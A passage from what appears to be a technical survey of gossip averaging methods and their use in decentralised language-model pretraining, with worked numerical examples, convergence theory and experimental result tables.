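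Spreading copies an item, whereas averaging blends many items into one. Receiving the same copy twice does no harm, but a node that counts the same contribution twice gets the wrong average. Spreading is the natural way to distribute a finished model, but to average 1,000 updates by spreading them, each node would have to collect all of them, as a central server does. With blending, every message stays the size of one model.

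Spreading and averaging also respond differently to the shape of the network. Giakkoupis, in *Tight bounds for rumor spreading in graphs of a given conductance*, proves that push and pull together reach everyone in at most the order of (log n)/φ rounds, where the conductance φ measures how well the worst-connected part of the network is linked to the rest. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, an item advances steadily in both directions and reaches every node in about 670 rounds, while averaging takes 1.4 million contacts per node. Mosk-Aoyama and Shah, in *Information Dissemination via Gossip*, use this difference to build an algorithm that estimates averages through spreading, and they give a network on which it beats the best pairwise scheme.

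### Push-sum

A one-way message that changes only the receiver's value shifts the average, just as a lost reply does in pairwise averaging. Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke (2003), in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information*, solved this by giving each node two numbers, a sum s and a weight w, which is unrelated to the weights of a model. At the start, s is the node's own value and w is 1. To send a message, a node keeps half of each number and sends the other half to a random node, which adds what it receives to its own s and w. Each node estimates the average as s/w.

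Suppose three nodes hold 8, 0 and 4, which average to 4, and take turns sending messages around a circle. In the original version all nodes send at once, but one message at a time is easier to follow.

| Message | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8/1 = 8 | 0/1 = 0 | 4/1 = 4 |
| 1 to 2 | 4/0.5 = 8 | 4/1.5 = 2.67 | 4/1 = 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 4/0.5 = 8 | 2/0.75 = 2.67 | 6/1.75 = 3.43 |
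| 3 to 1 | 7/1.375 = 5.09 | 2/0.75 = 2.67 | 3/0.875 = 3.43 |
| After a second circle | 6.375/1.484 = 4.29 | 2.75/0.719 = 3.83 | 2.875/0.797 = 3.61 |

Sending leaves a node's own estimate unchanged, because s and w shrink by the same factor. The receiver's new estimate lies between its old one and the sender's, so the estimates move closer together. If every estimate s/w settles on the same number c, that number must be the true average. The sums always add up to 12 and the weights to 3, so 12 = 3c and c = 4. In *Weighted Gossip*, Bénézit, Blondel and colleagues use this argument and prove that the estimates do converge on any connected network, including one with one-way links, as long as the random choices follow a stable pattern and each node always keeps part of what it holds. The paper leaves open how fast they converge on general networks. Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke had already shown that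 the error shrinks exponentially when any node can send to any other.

One-way messages also avoid an error that can occur in two-way exchange even when no message is lost. Jesus, Baquero and Almeida (2010), in *Dependability in Aggregation by Averaging*, show that pairwise gossip gives wrong results if a third node interrupts an exchange. Suppose node 1 holds 8, node 2 holds 0 and node 3 holds 4. Node 1 sends its value to node 2, which moves to 4 and replies with its old value. Before the reply arrives, node 3 contacts node 1, and both move to 6. Node 1 then averages its 6 with the late 0 and gets 3. The three values now add up to 13 instead of 12. To prevent this, a node has to refuse other contacts while it waits for a reply. In push-sum, delayed messages slow convergence but do no other harm.

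Lost messages do more damage. The sender has already given away half its sum and weight, and that half is lost with the message. If the first message in the table had been lost, the remaining totals would have been 8 and 2.5, and the nodes would have settled on 3.2. Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke let the sender take back whatever did not arrive, but Jesus and colleagues object that a sender cannot always know this, because a confirmation can get lost too. *Push sum with transmission failures* (2015) describes a better remedy, in which each message contains the total of everything sent so far. The receiver subtracts what it has already received, so the next message to arrive makes up for any that were lost. For a large model, this requires storing extra totals the size of the model.

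*Dynamic Approaches to In-Network Aggregation* (2008) points out that a departing node also takes its sum and weight with it. How much this changes the result depends heavily on when the node leaves. If node 1 left before the first message, the others would settle on 2, but if it left after the second circle, they would settle on 3.71, because by then its ratio is close to everyone else's.

Push-sum can produce totals as well as averages. If one node starts with weight 1 and all the others with 0, the ratio converges to the sum of the starting values. Participants in a training run could therefore add up how much text they had processed without a server, though the total would be only as reliable as the figures they reported.

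### Broadcast gossip and path averaging

A single radio transmission reaches every receiver in range. *Broadcast Gossip Algorithms for Consensus* (Aysal, Yildiz and colleagues, 2009) uses this for averaging. A random node broadcasts its value z, and every neighbour moves from x to (1 − q)x + qz, where q is a fixed fraction. The broadcaster keeps its value and does not need to identify the receivers.

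In *Broadcast gossip averaging algorithms*, Frasca and Fagnani (2010) report that if all nodes can hear one another, each broadcast multiplies the expected squared disagreement by (1 − q)². With q = ½, ten broadcasts reduce it by a factor of a million, however many nodes there are, whereas random pairs among 1,000 nodes need 13,800 contacts for the same reduction.

But ten broadcasts contain the values of at most ten nodes. With q = ½, the first broadcaster's value makes up about half of the final result, the second's a quarter and the third's an eighth. Averaged over all possible orders of broadcasting, the result equals the true average, but in any single run it misses. If the starting values are independent and have variance σ², Frasca and Fagnani's formula gives an expected squared error of

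σ² · q/(2 − q) · (1 − 1/n),

or about a third of σ² for q = ½. A thousand sensors would end up with an estimate about as accurate as the average of three readings. A smaller q lowers the error and slows agreement. At q = 0.1 the squared error is about 5% of σ², and a millionfold cut in disagreement takes 66 broadcasts.

The error shrinks in large networks where each node reaches only a few others, because no single broadcast dominates. Frasca and Fagnani prove this for rings and grids, and *The asymptotical error of broadcast gossip averaging algorithms* (2010) extends the result to expanders. Another solution is to keep a second number at each node, much as push-sum does. *Broadcast Gossip Algorithms for Consensus on Strongly Connected Digraphs* (2012) reports simulations in which this appears to bring every run to the exact average. Broadcast gossip loses its main advantage on the internet,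 where a node normally has to upload a separate copy for each receiver.

Path averaging deals with another difficulty of wireless networks, which is that values have to travel in short hops between neighbours. In *Order-Optimal Consensus Through Randomized Path Averaging* (Bénézit, Dimakis and colleagues, 2010), a node picks a random position on the map and sends a message towards it. Each node on the way adds its value. The last one computes the average and sends it back along the same route, and every node on the route adopts it. Ignoring constant factors, this takes no more than about n log n messages, compared with n² for pairwise gossip between radio neighbours. Nodes have to know their own and their neighbours' locations, and the return message has to arrive. Bénézit, Blondel and colleagues remove the return trip by sending push-sum pairs along the route, and in their simulations this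 took fewer messages in total. Machines on the internet rarely need path averaging because they can usually connect directly.

### A model that travels

Random-walk learning gives up the idea that every node should have its own value. There is one model, and the node i that currently holds it takes a training step on its own data,

θ ← θ − ηgᵢ(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, gᵢ is the gradient on node i's data and η is the step size. Node i then sends the model to a random neighbour, which does the same. This is random-walk SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of training by small gradient steps. It suits data that has to stay where it is, such as messages on phones, because only the model moves.

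A model passed along a simple random walk visits each node in proportion to the node's number of links, so the data of a node with ten links would count five times as much as that of a node with two. To correct this, node i can pick a neighbour j at random and send the model there with probability min(1, dᵢ/dⱼ), where d is the number of links, and otherwise keep it for another turn. In the long run, the model then spends equal time at every node.

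The longer the walk's mixing time, the more hops it takes for each node's share of visits to settle near its long-run value. Visits separated by less than the mixing time tend to be to the same part of the network, so if the mixing time is 50 hops, 5,000 hops provide only about 100 nearly independent samples of the nodes. If the network has a bottleneck, the model trains on one side's data for a long time and may lose much of what it learned from the other. These effects matter little if all nodes draw their text from one well-shuffled collection, since the model then trains on the same mixture at every node.

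Speed is a bigger obstacle for large models. Even if any node can send to any other, a walk takes about 7,500 hops on average to visit all of 1,000 nodes, because it keeps returning to nodes it has already visited. On a ring it takes about 500,000. Each hop takes 71 minutes for a 32-gigabyte model at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, so 7,500 hops would take about a year. At any moment, 999 of the 1,000 nodes would be idle.

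A single copy is also fragile. If the node holding the model fails on average once every 1,000 hops, the model has about a 0.06% chance of surviving 7,500 hops. Earlier hosts may have kept old versions to restart from, but they have no easy way to tell that the model has been lost. In a fully connected network of 1,000 nodes, the model returns to a given node every 1,000 hops on average, but one absence in a thousand lasts more than 6,900 hops. If every node waited that long before launching a replacement, false alarms would be about as frequent as real losses.

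The usual solution is to run several copies of the model at once. With ten copies and the same failure rate, the chance that at least one survives 1,000 hops is 99%. Without replacement, all the copies would eventually be lost, so nodes have to duplicate the remaining ones about as fast as others are lost. A node can estimate how many copies are left from how recently each one visited, then duplicate one when there seem to be too few and end one when there seem to be too many. Duplicates diverge as they train on different data, so the run ends with several different models unless the nodes merge them.

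In gossip learning, the extreme case of duplication, every node starts its own model and all the models travel at once. A node that receives a model typically averages it with the last one it had, trains the result on its own data and sends it on. All nodes stay busy, and losing a model does little harm. However, each node again holds a full copy, and the merging step is a one-way form of gossip averaging. Merging can also reduce the number of copies. Bénézit, Dimakis and colleagues mention an averaging scheme by Savas and colleagues in which values travel on random walks and combine when they meet. It needs about as few messages as path averaging and no knowledge of locations, but the nodes that a value has left do not keep an up-to-date estimate.

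The table compares the methods for 1,000 nodes that can all reach one another, except that path averaging assumes a wireless network.

| Method | Nodes with a usable result at any moment | How fast news of one node's data reaches the rest | What a node must know about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise averaging | All, approximately, once they have mixed | Blended in after about ten contacts per node | A partner that can reply |
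| Epidemic spreading | Every node that has the item | As an exact copy, in about 14 to 17 rounds | How to find random partners, and roughly when to stop |
| Push-sum | All, approximately, once they have mixed | Blended in after a number of rounds proportional to log n | An address to send to |
| Broadcast gossip | All, but with a value that misses the average | At once if the node broadcasts early, barely if late | Nothing |
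| Path averaging | All, approximately, once they have mixed | To a whole route in one round trip | Its own location and its neighbours' |
| One travelling model | One, though earlier hosts may keep old versions | About 7,500 hops until the model has visited everyone | Its neighbours, and their numbers of links if these differ |
| Several travelling models | One per surviving copy | Separately for each copy, unless copies merge | The same, plus an estimate of how many copies survive |
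| Gossip learning | All, each with a different model | With each model that passes through, and faster through merging | An address to send to |

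## Averaging while the model is still learning

Gossip never brings replicas into full agreement while they are still training, because each node's own steps keep adding to the disagreement. The size of that disagreement depends on the learning rate and on how well the exchanges mix the models.

### A gradient step, then an exchange

The basic method is decentralised SGD. In each round, every node takes a gradient step on its own data and then averages the result with its peers' results:

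xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − ηgⱼ).

Here xᵢ stands for all the weights of node i's model, gⱼ is the gradient that node j computed from its own batch, and η is the learning rate. The number wᵢⱼ is the share of node j's model in node i's new one, which is one half for both partners in a pairwise exchange. The shares are symmetric and add up to 1, so exchanges still preserve the average of all the models.

*Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gave this method its first strong theoretical case. Lian and colleagues proved that, in a long enough run, decentralised training needs about as much total computation as training with a server, while the busiest node handles much less traffic. Researchers had previously treated it as a compromise for networks that could not support a central server. In tests on up to 112 GPUs, decentralised training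 was up to ten times as fast as centralised methods when bandwidth was low or delays were long.

In their version, a node averages its weights first and then applies a gradient computed from the weights it had before averaging. This lets the node exchange weights while it computes the gradient. The proof covers either order.

### Where disagreement settles

Suppose that all nodes draw their text from one well-shuffled collection. Each node's gradient is then the true gradient plus random noise from its particular batch. The true gradient moves all the replicas in roughly the same direction, so only the noise drives them apart. If the noise has variance σ², summed over all the weights, one step adds about η²σ² to the disagreement D, the mean squared distance between the replicas and their average. If the exchange then multiplies the disagreement by ρ, one round changes D to

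ρ(D + η²σ²).

The disagreement stops growing when this equals D, which happens at

D = ρη²σ² / (1 − ρ).

When all nodes pair off at random, ρ is roughly 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, D settles at η²σ², and replicas that start identical come within 1% of this level after seven rounds. In a ring of about 50 nodes, each averaging with both its neighbours, ρ is 0.99. D then settles at 99η²σ², and replicas that start identical take about 460 rounds to come within 1% of that level.

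The formula is accurate for random pairing, which reduces every pattern of disagreement at the same expected rate. For the ring it is only an upper limit, because ρ describes the pattern that fades most slowly, a gradual change from one side of the ring to the other. Most of the noise consists of differences between nearby nodes, which fade much faster. Summing over all the patterns gives a level of about 6η²σ².

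In either network, better mixing lowers the disagreement, but only a falling learning rate can bring it close to zero. Halving η halves the typical distance between a replica and the average. Training runs normally lower the learning rate towards the end, which brings the replicas closer together. In the NoLoCo experiments, Kolehmainen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 between the spread of the weights and the learning rate.

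### How fast the average model learns

In *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020), the standard convergence theorem covers fixed networks, random pairings and local steps together. It gives the number of steps T after which the squared gradient of the average model, itself averaged over the run, is at most ε. With p = 1 − ρ and one exchange per step, and leaving out constant factors,

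T ≈ L·F₀ · [ σ²/(nε²) + (ζ + σ√p)/(pε^(3/2)) + 1/(pε) ].

F₀ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. L is the limit on how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move, and a loss with such a limit is called smooth. ζ measures how much the nodes' data differ, and is zero if the nodes all draw from the same collection.

Only the second and third terms depend on the network, through p. The first term comes from gradient noise and is inversely proportional to the number of nodes, n. It grows fastest as ε gets smaller, so in a long enough run it outweighs the others. Doubling the number of nodes then halves the number of steps needed, however poorly connected the nodes are. Koloskova and colleagues checked this on a small least-squares problem with 25 nodes. When the noise was high, a ring needed about as many steps as a fully connected network.

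But "long enough" can be very long. With identical data and ignoring constants, the first term is largest only when ε is below pσ²/n². Moving from ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 0.99 makes this threshold 50 times lower, and because the first term grows as 1/ε², reaching it takes 2,500 times as many steps. A real run may well end before then. The network matters more if the nodes' data differ. Koloskova and colleagues prove that, for some simple losses, no better analysis can remove the slowdown.

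### When disagreement harms the model

Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, asked how much disagreement training can tolerate. They proved that decentralised SGD converges as fast as training with exact averaging if the disagreement never exceeds

ησ²/(Ln) + ‖∇f‖²/(8L²),

where ∇f is the true gradient at the average model. This critical level does not depend on the network. The network only determines whether the replicas stay below it.

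Near the end of training, when the true gradient is small, comparing the first term with the level at which disagreement settles gives the condition η ≤ (1 − ρ)/(ρLn). The largest safe learning rate is therefore 99 times lower for ρ = 0.99 than for ρ = 0.5. The alternative is to make k exchanges after each step, which changes the factor from ρ to ρᵏ, so 69 exchanges turn 0.99 into 0.5.

Nobody can calculate L for a real neural network, so Kong and colleagues looked for the critical level by experiment. They trained a small image classifier on a ring of 64 nodes for 300 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters. They switched between gossip and exact averaging at these points so they could see when disagreement did the most damage.

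| How the nodes averaged | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exactly, throughout | 92.7% |
| By gossip, throughout | 89.9% |
| By gossip until the first cut, then exactly | 90.3% |
| The same, but with extra exchanges that kept replicas within a quarter of their usual maximum distance | 92.5% |
| By gossip only between the two cuts | 93.1% |
| By gossip only after the second cut | 92.2% |

Most of the damage came early, when the learning rate was highest. A moderate amount of disagreement did little harm even then, and in the middle of the run it slightly improved the result. Kong and colleagues suggest that it acts as noise that helps the model do well on data it has not seen.

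These results also suggest that a developer who lets replicas drift is unlikely to fully repair the model by averaging them at the end. Final averaging removes the disagreement between replicas, but they have already trained on gradients computed at different points. Exact averaging throughout the second half of the run recovered only 0.4 of the 2.8 percentage points lost to gossip. Longer training also helped little, as another 100 passes before the first cut added at most 0.3 points in a similar test with 32 nodes. A single average at the end probably would not do better on such a network.

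A 64-node ring is a hard case, though, because it mixes slowly. On a 16-node ring, using gossip throughout training made the result only half a point worse. In a preliminary test that trained a small translation model on 32 nodes, a better-connected network kept disagreement low enough to match exact averaging without extra exchanges.

### Why the spectral gap can mislead

The theorem of Koloskova and colleagues suggests that a network with a larger spectral gap should train better. *Beyond spectral gap* (2022) found that this prediction failed on identically distributed data. The experiments trained an image classifier on 32 nodes and compared networks at their best learning rates. A star, in which every node is linked only to a central one, trained worse than a ring, even though the star's spectral gap is 0.031 and the ring's is 0.013.

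The spectral gap reflects only how quickly the slowest pattern of disagreement fades. In the star, each outer node keeps 31/32 of its own model in every exchange, so almost every pattern fades slowly. In the ring, each node averages its model equally with those of its two neighbours, so only a few patterns that stretch around the whole ring fade slowly. Training adds fresh noise at every step, so it benefits more from quick averaging with a few neighbours than from eventual agreement with everyone.

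The paper replaces the spectral gap with an "effective number of neighbours". It compares how much noise builds up in a node that works alone with how much builds up when the nodes average:

n_eff = [1/(1 − γ)] / [(1/n) Σ λᵢ²/(1 − γλᵢ²)].

The λᵢ are all the eigenvalues of the averaging matrix, not just the second largest, and γ is the fraction of the old noise variance that remains after each step. With γ = 0.951, the value that best fits the experiments, the formula gives about nine for the ring and just over two for the star. This measure predicted the ranking of the networks much better than the spectral gap did.

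Less noise allows a higher learning rate, which accounts for most of the gain in speed. Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi work this out exactly for a simple quadratic loss in *Beyond spectral gap (extended)* (2023). At a noise level of 100 on their scale, the best learning rate is 0.01 for a node alone and 0.24 for 32 nodes that average exactly. The best rate for a ring falls in between. As the ring grows, its spectral gap shrinks towards zero, but training gets faster until the benefit levels off.

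At the best learning rate, the replicas on a sparse network stay close to their neighbours but not necessarily to the average of the whole group. Keeping them all close to that average would require a lower learning rate, which would slow training. A well-tuned run can therefore contain replicas that differ considerably during training.

When the nodes have different data, their models would disagree even without noise. Vogels and colleagues show that, at a constant learning rate, each node settles at weights where the pull of its own data balances the pull of its neighbours' models. These weights generally differ from node to node and from the best weights for the combined data, and they converge on the best weights only as the learning rate falls. If distant parts of the network hold very different data, the spectral gap matters again.

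The proofs in both papers assume a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss is not convex. The distinction between the two measures also matters mainly for fixed, sparse networks, because when any two nodes can pair off at random, all patterns fade at the same rate in expectation.

### Local steps, Adam and momentum

Runs over the internet differ from basic decentralised SGD in several ways. The nodes usually take many local steps between exchanges. With H local steps, the noise adds Hη²σ² before the next exchange, and the disagreement peaks just before that exchange at

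Hη²σ² / (1 − ρ).

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for a convex loss and plain gradient steps, assuming that all replicas move in the same direction on average. For H = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the disagreement peaks at 200η²σ², compared with 100η²σ² before each exact averaging in DiLoCo with the same H. Random pairing thus only doubles a disagreement that DiLoCo already tolerates. In the theorem of Koloskova and colleagues, taking ten times as many local steps has the same effect as dividing p by ten.

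Language models also train with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, or its variant AdamW. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients consistently point one way therefore moves by roughly η per step, whatever their size. Disagreement still grows with the learning rate, but the amount each step adds is no longer η²σ². The nodes' running averages also drift apart, and exchanging weights does not bring them back together. The theorems described so far cover plain gradient steps. DAdam, a gossip version of Adam, has a convergence guarantee, but its nodes exchange weights after every step.

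Momentum, which DiLoCo uses in its second optimizer, can speed up agreement as well as learning. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, prove this for their method GASLoC. They describe the network by a constant χ, which is larger when the network mixes more slowly. They call χ the spectral gap, although it behaves like the inverse of one. Without momentum, each round multiplies the slowest-shrinking pattern of disagreement by about 1 − 1/χ. Momentum pushes a shrinking pattern further in the same direction, and with the right amount of it the factor falls to about 1 − 1/√χ.

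For χ = 100, these factors are 0.99 and 0.9, so reducing the distance between replicas a thousandfold takes about 690 rounds without momentum and 66 with it. On a ring, χ grows as n², so the number of rounds grows as n² without momentum but only as n with it. Faster agreement lets the nodes take larger steps when they combine their work.

The proof applies to a fixed network, identically distributed data and plain gradient steps. Cagnasso and colleagues used AdamW in their experiments but not in the proof. The improvement from χ to √χ also helps little with random pairing, where χ is already close to 1. The proof for random pairs uses no momentum.

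### What the proofs leave open

For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, these theorems show that if the loss is smooth, the average model approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This point need not be the lowest, and different runs may reach different stationary points. No node holds the average model during a gossip run unless someone computes it.

Smoothness guarantees that a replica close enough to the average has a similar loss, but that loss is averaged over all the training text, so convergence theorems of this kind don't rule out large differences between replicas on rare tasks. Suppose that one token in a million concerns some dangerous task, and that two replicas differ by 5 in their loss on those tokens, enough for one to be competent and the other useless. If they performed equally on everything else, their overall losses would differ by only 0.000005.

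Distance between weights is also an unreliable guide to differences in behaviour. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on eight nodes and compared each replica's predictions with those of the average model, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With random pairing, the distance between weights peaked at 235 and the distance between predictions at 0.24. In a second method, the nodes averaged their weights exactly in the background, but each node added its own latest update without averaging it. The distance between weights was smaller, at 145, but the distance between predictions was larger, at 0.34. In a test of another method, training broke down while the replicas' weights were still close together, and the distance between predictions was the only clear warning sign.

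Comparing predictions is therefore more informative than comparing weights, but the result still depends on the text used. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues compared predictions on one fixed batch of held-out text, and only for the 100 next tokens to which the average model gave the highest probability. Replicas could make similar predictions on such a test and still respond differently to a rare request.

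## Language models pretrained by gossip

Since 2025, several groups have used gossip to pretrain language models, that is, to train them from scratch to predict text. The largest have about seven billion weights. The experiments show how gossip works with realistic optimizers and losses, which the convergence theory covers only in part. Most compare gossip with full synchronisation, in which the nodes average their gradients exactly at every step, and with DiLoCo, in which they average exactly after many local steps.

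Some papers give the loss on held-out text and others the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that loss. A model with a perplexity of 16 is on average as uncertain as if choosing between 16 equally likely tokens. A rise of 0.05 in the loss raises the perplexity by about 5%. Figures from different papers are not directly comparable, because the papers use different texts and split them into tokens differently.

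### Random pairs and random routes

NoLoCo, developed at the company Gensyn, combines gossip with a model split into pipeline stages. The largest experiment used four stages with 16 replicas of each, on 64 GPUs.

At every training step, a random seed determines new routes through the stages. A node with the first stage may send its activations to any of the 16 nodes with the second stage, and the gradients return the same way. After 50 steps, the nodes that share a stage form random pairs. Suppose node i started these 50 steps with the weights φᵢ and training changed them by Δᵢ. If its partner is node j, it starts the next 50 steps from φᵢ + δᵢ, where

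δᵢ = α · (previous δᵢ) + β · (Δᵢ + Δⱼ)/2 − γ · (φᵢ − φⱼ)/2.

The number α sets how much earlier movement carries over as momentum, β scales the pair's average progress, and γ sets how strongly the partners' weights pull together. Kolehmainen and colleagues used α = 0.5 and β = 0.7. Suppose the partners hold 10 and 14 for some weight, and training changes these by −1 and −2. With γ = 0.7 and no momentum yet, the pair's average progress moves both values by −1.05, and the pull moves each value 1.4 towards the other. The partners end up with 10.35 and 11.55, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 1.2.

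The random routes also bring the replicas closer, because each node trains on activations from many different copies of the previous stage. Kolehmainen and colleagues measured this effect with the pairwise averaging switched off. Random routes made the spread of the weights about 15% smaller than fixed routes did in a model with 125 million weights, and about 10% smaller in one with 1.3 billion. The effect is modest, so the pairwise averaging is probably the main reason the replicas stay close.

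The table gives perplexities on C4, a collection of web pages.

| Weights | Replicas | Stages | Full synchronisation | DiLoCo | NoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 8 | 1 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| 125 million | 16 | 2 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 8 | 2 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 16 | 2 | 18.8 | 23.2 | 23.4 |
| 6.8 billion | 16 | 4 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

NoLoCo did better than DiLoCo in six of eight configurations on C4 and in all eight on a collection of Reddit posts, where the largest model reached a perplexity of 17.5, compared with 18.0 for DiLoCo. This is surprising, since DiLoCo averages exactly. Kolehmainen and colleagues suggest that small differences between replicas keep the model from overfitting. NoLoCo may also have done better because its nodes exchanged weights every 50 steps, and DiLoCo's only every 100. Both methods did worse than full synchronisation.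 On C4, NoLoCo's perplexity was 6% higher for the largest model and 30% higher for the smallest with 16 replicas.

The case for NoLoCo rests more on speed. Kolehmainen and colleagues put full copies of the 1.3-billion-weight model on 32 GPUs and limited the links to 100 megabits per second. With 100 local steps between exchanges, a training step took 15.3 seconds on average with NoLoCo and 61.8 seconds with DiLoCo. With full synchronisation it took 5,368 seconds, or about an hour and a half. The same table gives steps per second, which imply that the times are for 100 steps. That cannot be right, because sending 1.3 billion weights at two bytes each over such a link takes 208 seconds. The fourfold advantage over DiLoCo is the same either way.

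That advantage depends on the set-up. With 50 local steps, as in the perplexity tests, NoLoCo would exchange twice as often and its lead over DiLoCo would shrink to about twofold. The fourfold figure is also close to what Kolehmainen and colleagues calculate for a tree all-reduce, where the number of successive transfers grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. According to Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, the most efficient kind of all-reduce needs at most about twice the bandwidth of a pairwise exchange. Whichever kind of all-reduce it is compared with, NoLoCo has the advantage that a pair waits only for its slower member. In a simulation with 1,024 nodes of varying speed, waiting for the slowest node put DiLoCo about 20% behind NoLoCo, not counting transfer time.

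### How many peers are enough

GASLoC allows a cleaner comparison with DiLoCo, because the two methods differ only in which nodes exchange weights. In GASLoC, each node i takes H local steps, which bring its weights from xᵢ to yᵢ. It then swaps yᵢ with one or two random peers, averages the weights it receives with yᵢ, and passes the difference between xᵢ and this average to an outer optimizer with momentum. DiLoCo follows the same steps, except that each node averages its weights with those of all the others.

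Cagnasso and colleagues trained a 551-million-weight model on 11 billion tokens, with 30 local steps between exchanges. The final losses were as follows.

| Who exchanges | 8 replicas | 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes (DiLoCo) | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| Two random peers | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| One random peer | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| Both neighbours on a fixed ring | 2.68 | 2.79 |

Averaging with two random peers worked as well as exact averaging with 8 replicas. With 16 replicas, perplexity was about 5% higher than with exact averaging, and with a single random peer it was about 15% higher. The fixed ring did slightly better than single random peers with 16 replicas, even though information takes much longer to get round a ring. Each node on the ring averages three models instead of two, which seems to matter more than the slower spread in a group this small. In larger groups the order reverses. With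 32 replicas of a 134-million-weight model, the loss was 3.81 on the ring, 3.66 with one random peer and 3.53 with DiLoCo.

An older method, DAdam, exchanges weights after every step and has no outer momentum. A node averages the weights that it and its neighbours held before the step, then adds its own latest Adam update:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + (yᵢ − xᵢ).

The exchange can happen while the node computes its update, as in the method of Lian and colleagues. With 16 replicas of the 551-million-weight model, DAdam reached a loss of 2.70 when every node exchanged with every other. GASLoC reached 2.69 with two random peers per step, and full synchronisation reached 2.64. DAdam does not adapt well to rare exchanges. Cagnasso and colleagues built a version with 30 local steps, and its loss rose to 2.97 even though every node exchanged with every other.

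GASLoC nodes do not all have to take the same number of local steps. Cagnasso and colleagues simulated a node with a tenth of the bandwidth of the other seven. The other nodes had to wait for it under DiLoCo. Under GASLoC with one peer per round, the slow node took 15 local steps while the others took 30, and with two peers it took only one step. GASLoC reached a similar loss in less time. Because step counts can differ, nodes in the same run may do very different amounts of computation.

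### Averaging in the background

Factored Gossip DiLoCo, from Pluralis Research, reduces waiting in another way. At the start of a round, a node sends out its weights for averaging and keeps training its own copy. When the average is ready, the node adds the changes from that training to it. Suppose training changes the earlier partners' values of 10 and 14 by −1 and −2. The average of 10 and 14 is 12, so the partners end up with 11 and 10 if the outer optimizer simply adds the changes. The nodes can also average the changes before adding them, which would give both 10.5, but they have to stop training while they do so.

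Each of the two exchanges can involve all nodes, random pairs or no nodes. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues compared these options on a model with 1.5 billion weights, with 100 local steps per round. The table below gives perplexities after 10 billion tokens, and its last column comes from a simulator.

| Exchange in the background | Exchange while nodes wait | Perplexity, 8 replicas | Perplexity, 16 replicas | Share of time spent computing, 8 replicas at 200 megabits per second |
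|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All nodes (DiLoCo) | 18.65 | 19.99 | 53% |
| All nodes | Pairs | 18.80 | 20.70 | 66% |
| Pairs | Pairs | 19.37 | 22.24 | 66% |
| All nodes | None | 19.42 | 21.39 | 100% |

Full synchronisation reached a perplexity of 17.53 with 8 replicas and 17.22 with 16, but its nodes would have spent only about 1% of their time computing. Only the version that uses pairs in both exchanges relies on gossip alone. Its perplexity was 4% above DiLoCo's with 8 replicas and 11% above it with 16. With longer training, the gap with 8 replicas narrowed to 2% after 30 billion tokens. The version closest to DiLoCo still performs an all-reduce among all nodes and merely hides most of the wait.

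Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues simulated a 5% connection failure rate. An all-reduce had to start again after a failure, whereas a pair could skip the exchange, with slightly weaker mixing as a result. The version that used only pairwise exchanges therefore lost no computing time.

The same group also tried to reproduce NoLoCo's results without the random routes. With NoLoCo's own settings, the 1.5-billion-weight model reached a perplexity of 22.65, far worse than DiLoCo's 18.65. With DiLoCo's settings, training broke down after about 5,000 steps. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues suspect the main cause is that NoLoCo's form of momentum lacks the look-ahead step in DiLoCo's, though they did not test this. They also suggest that NoLoCo needs its random routes to remain stable.

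The routes cannot be the whole explanation, because NoLoCo still did better than DiLoCo when Gensyn tested eight full copies of the smallest model, which left no routes to randomise. But that model was twelve times smaller, and Gensyn ran DiLoCo with a momentum of 0.3, which worked better in its set-up than the usual 0.9. Gensyn and Pluralis also develop rival systems. In the GASLoC experiments, which come from universities, one or two random peers never did better than DiLoCo at 30 local steps. Gossip among pairs therefore probably reduces quality somewhat, and more as replicas are added, even if NoLoCo avoided this in most of its own tests.

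### Small messages to many peers

If more peers improve the result, a natural idea is to send less data to each. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) sends only about 3% of the weights in each message.

After every training step, a node divides its weights into blocks of 4,096 and picks the 128 in each block that have changed most since it last sent them, with older changes counting slightly less. It sends the values and positions of these weights. A receiver averages each value with its own and with those from any other peers that sent the same weight. It keeps its own value for any weight that nobody sent. Changes too small to send add up in the sender's memory until they are large enough, a technique called error feedback. Earlier methods of this kind sent only the changes in the weights, so a receiver had to have tracked the sender's model from the start to interpret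 them. SPICE sends the values themselves, adjusted for the stored changes, so a node can switch to new peers in every round.

With messages this small, a node can contact half the replicas. The table shows final losses for a 134-million-weight model trained on 2.7 billion tokens, with an exchange after every step. Full synchronisation reached a loss of 3.17.

| Method | 8 replicas | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
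|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, half of all replicas | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.23 |
| SPICE, four peers | 3.19 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.39 | 3.52 |
| GASLoC, two peers | 3.19 | 3.21 | 3.24 | 3.31 | 3.37 |
| DAdam, all other replicas | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.42 |

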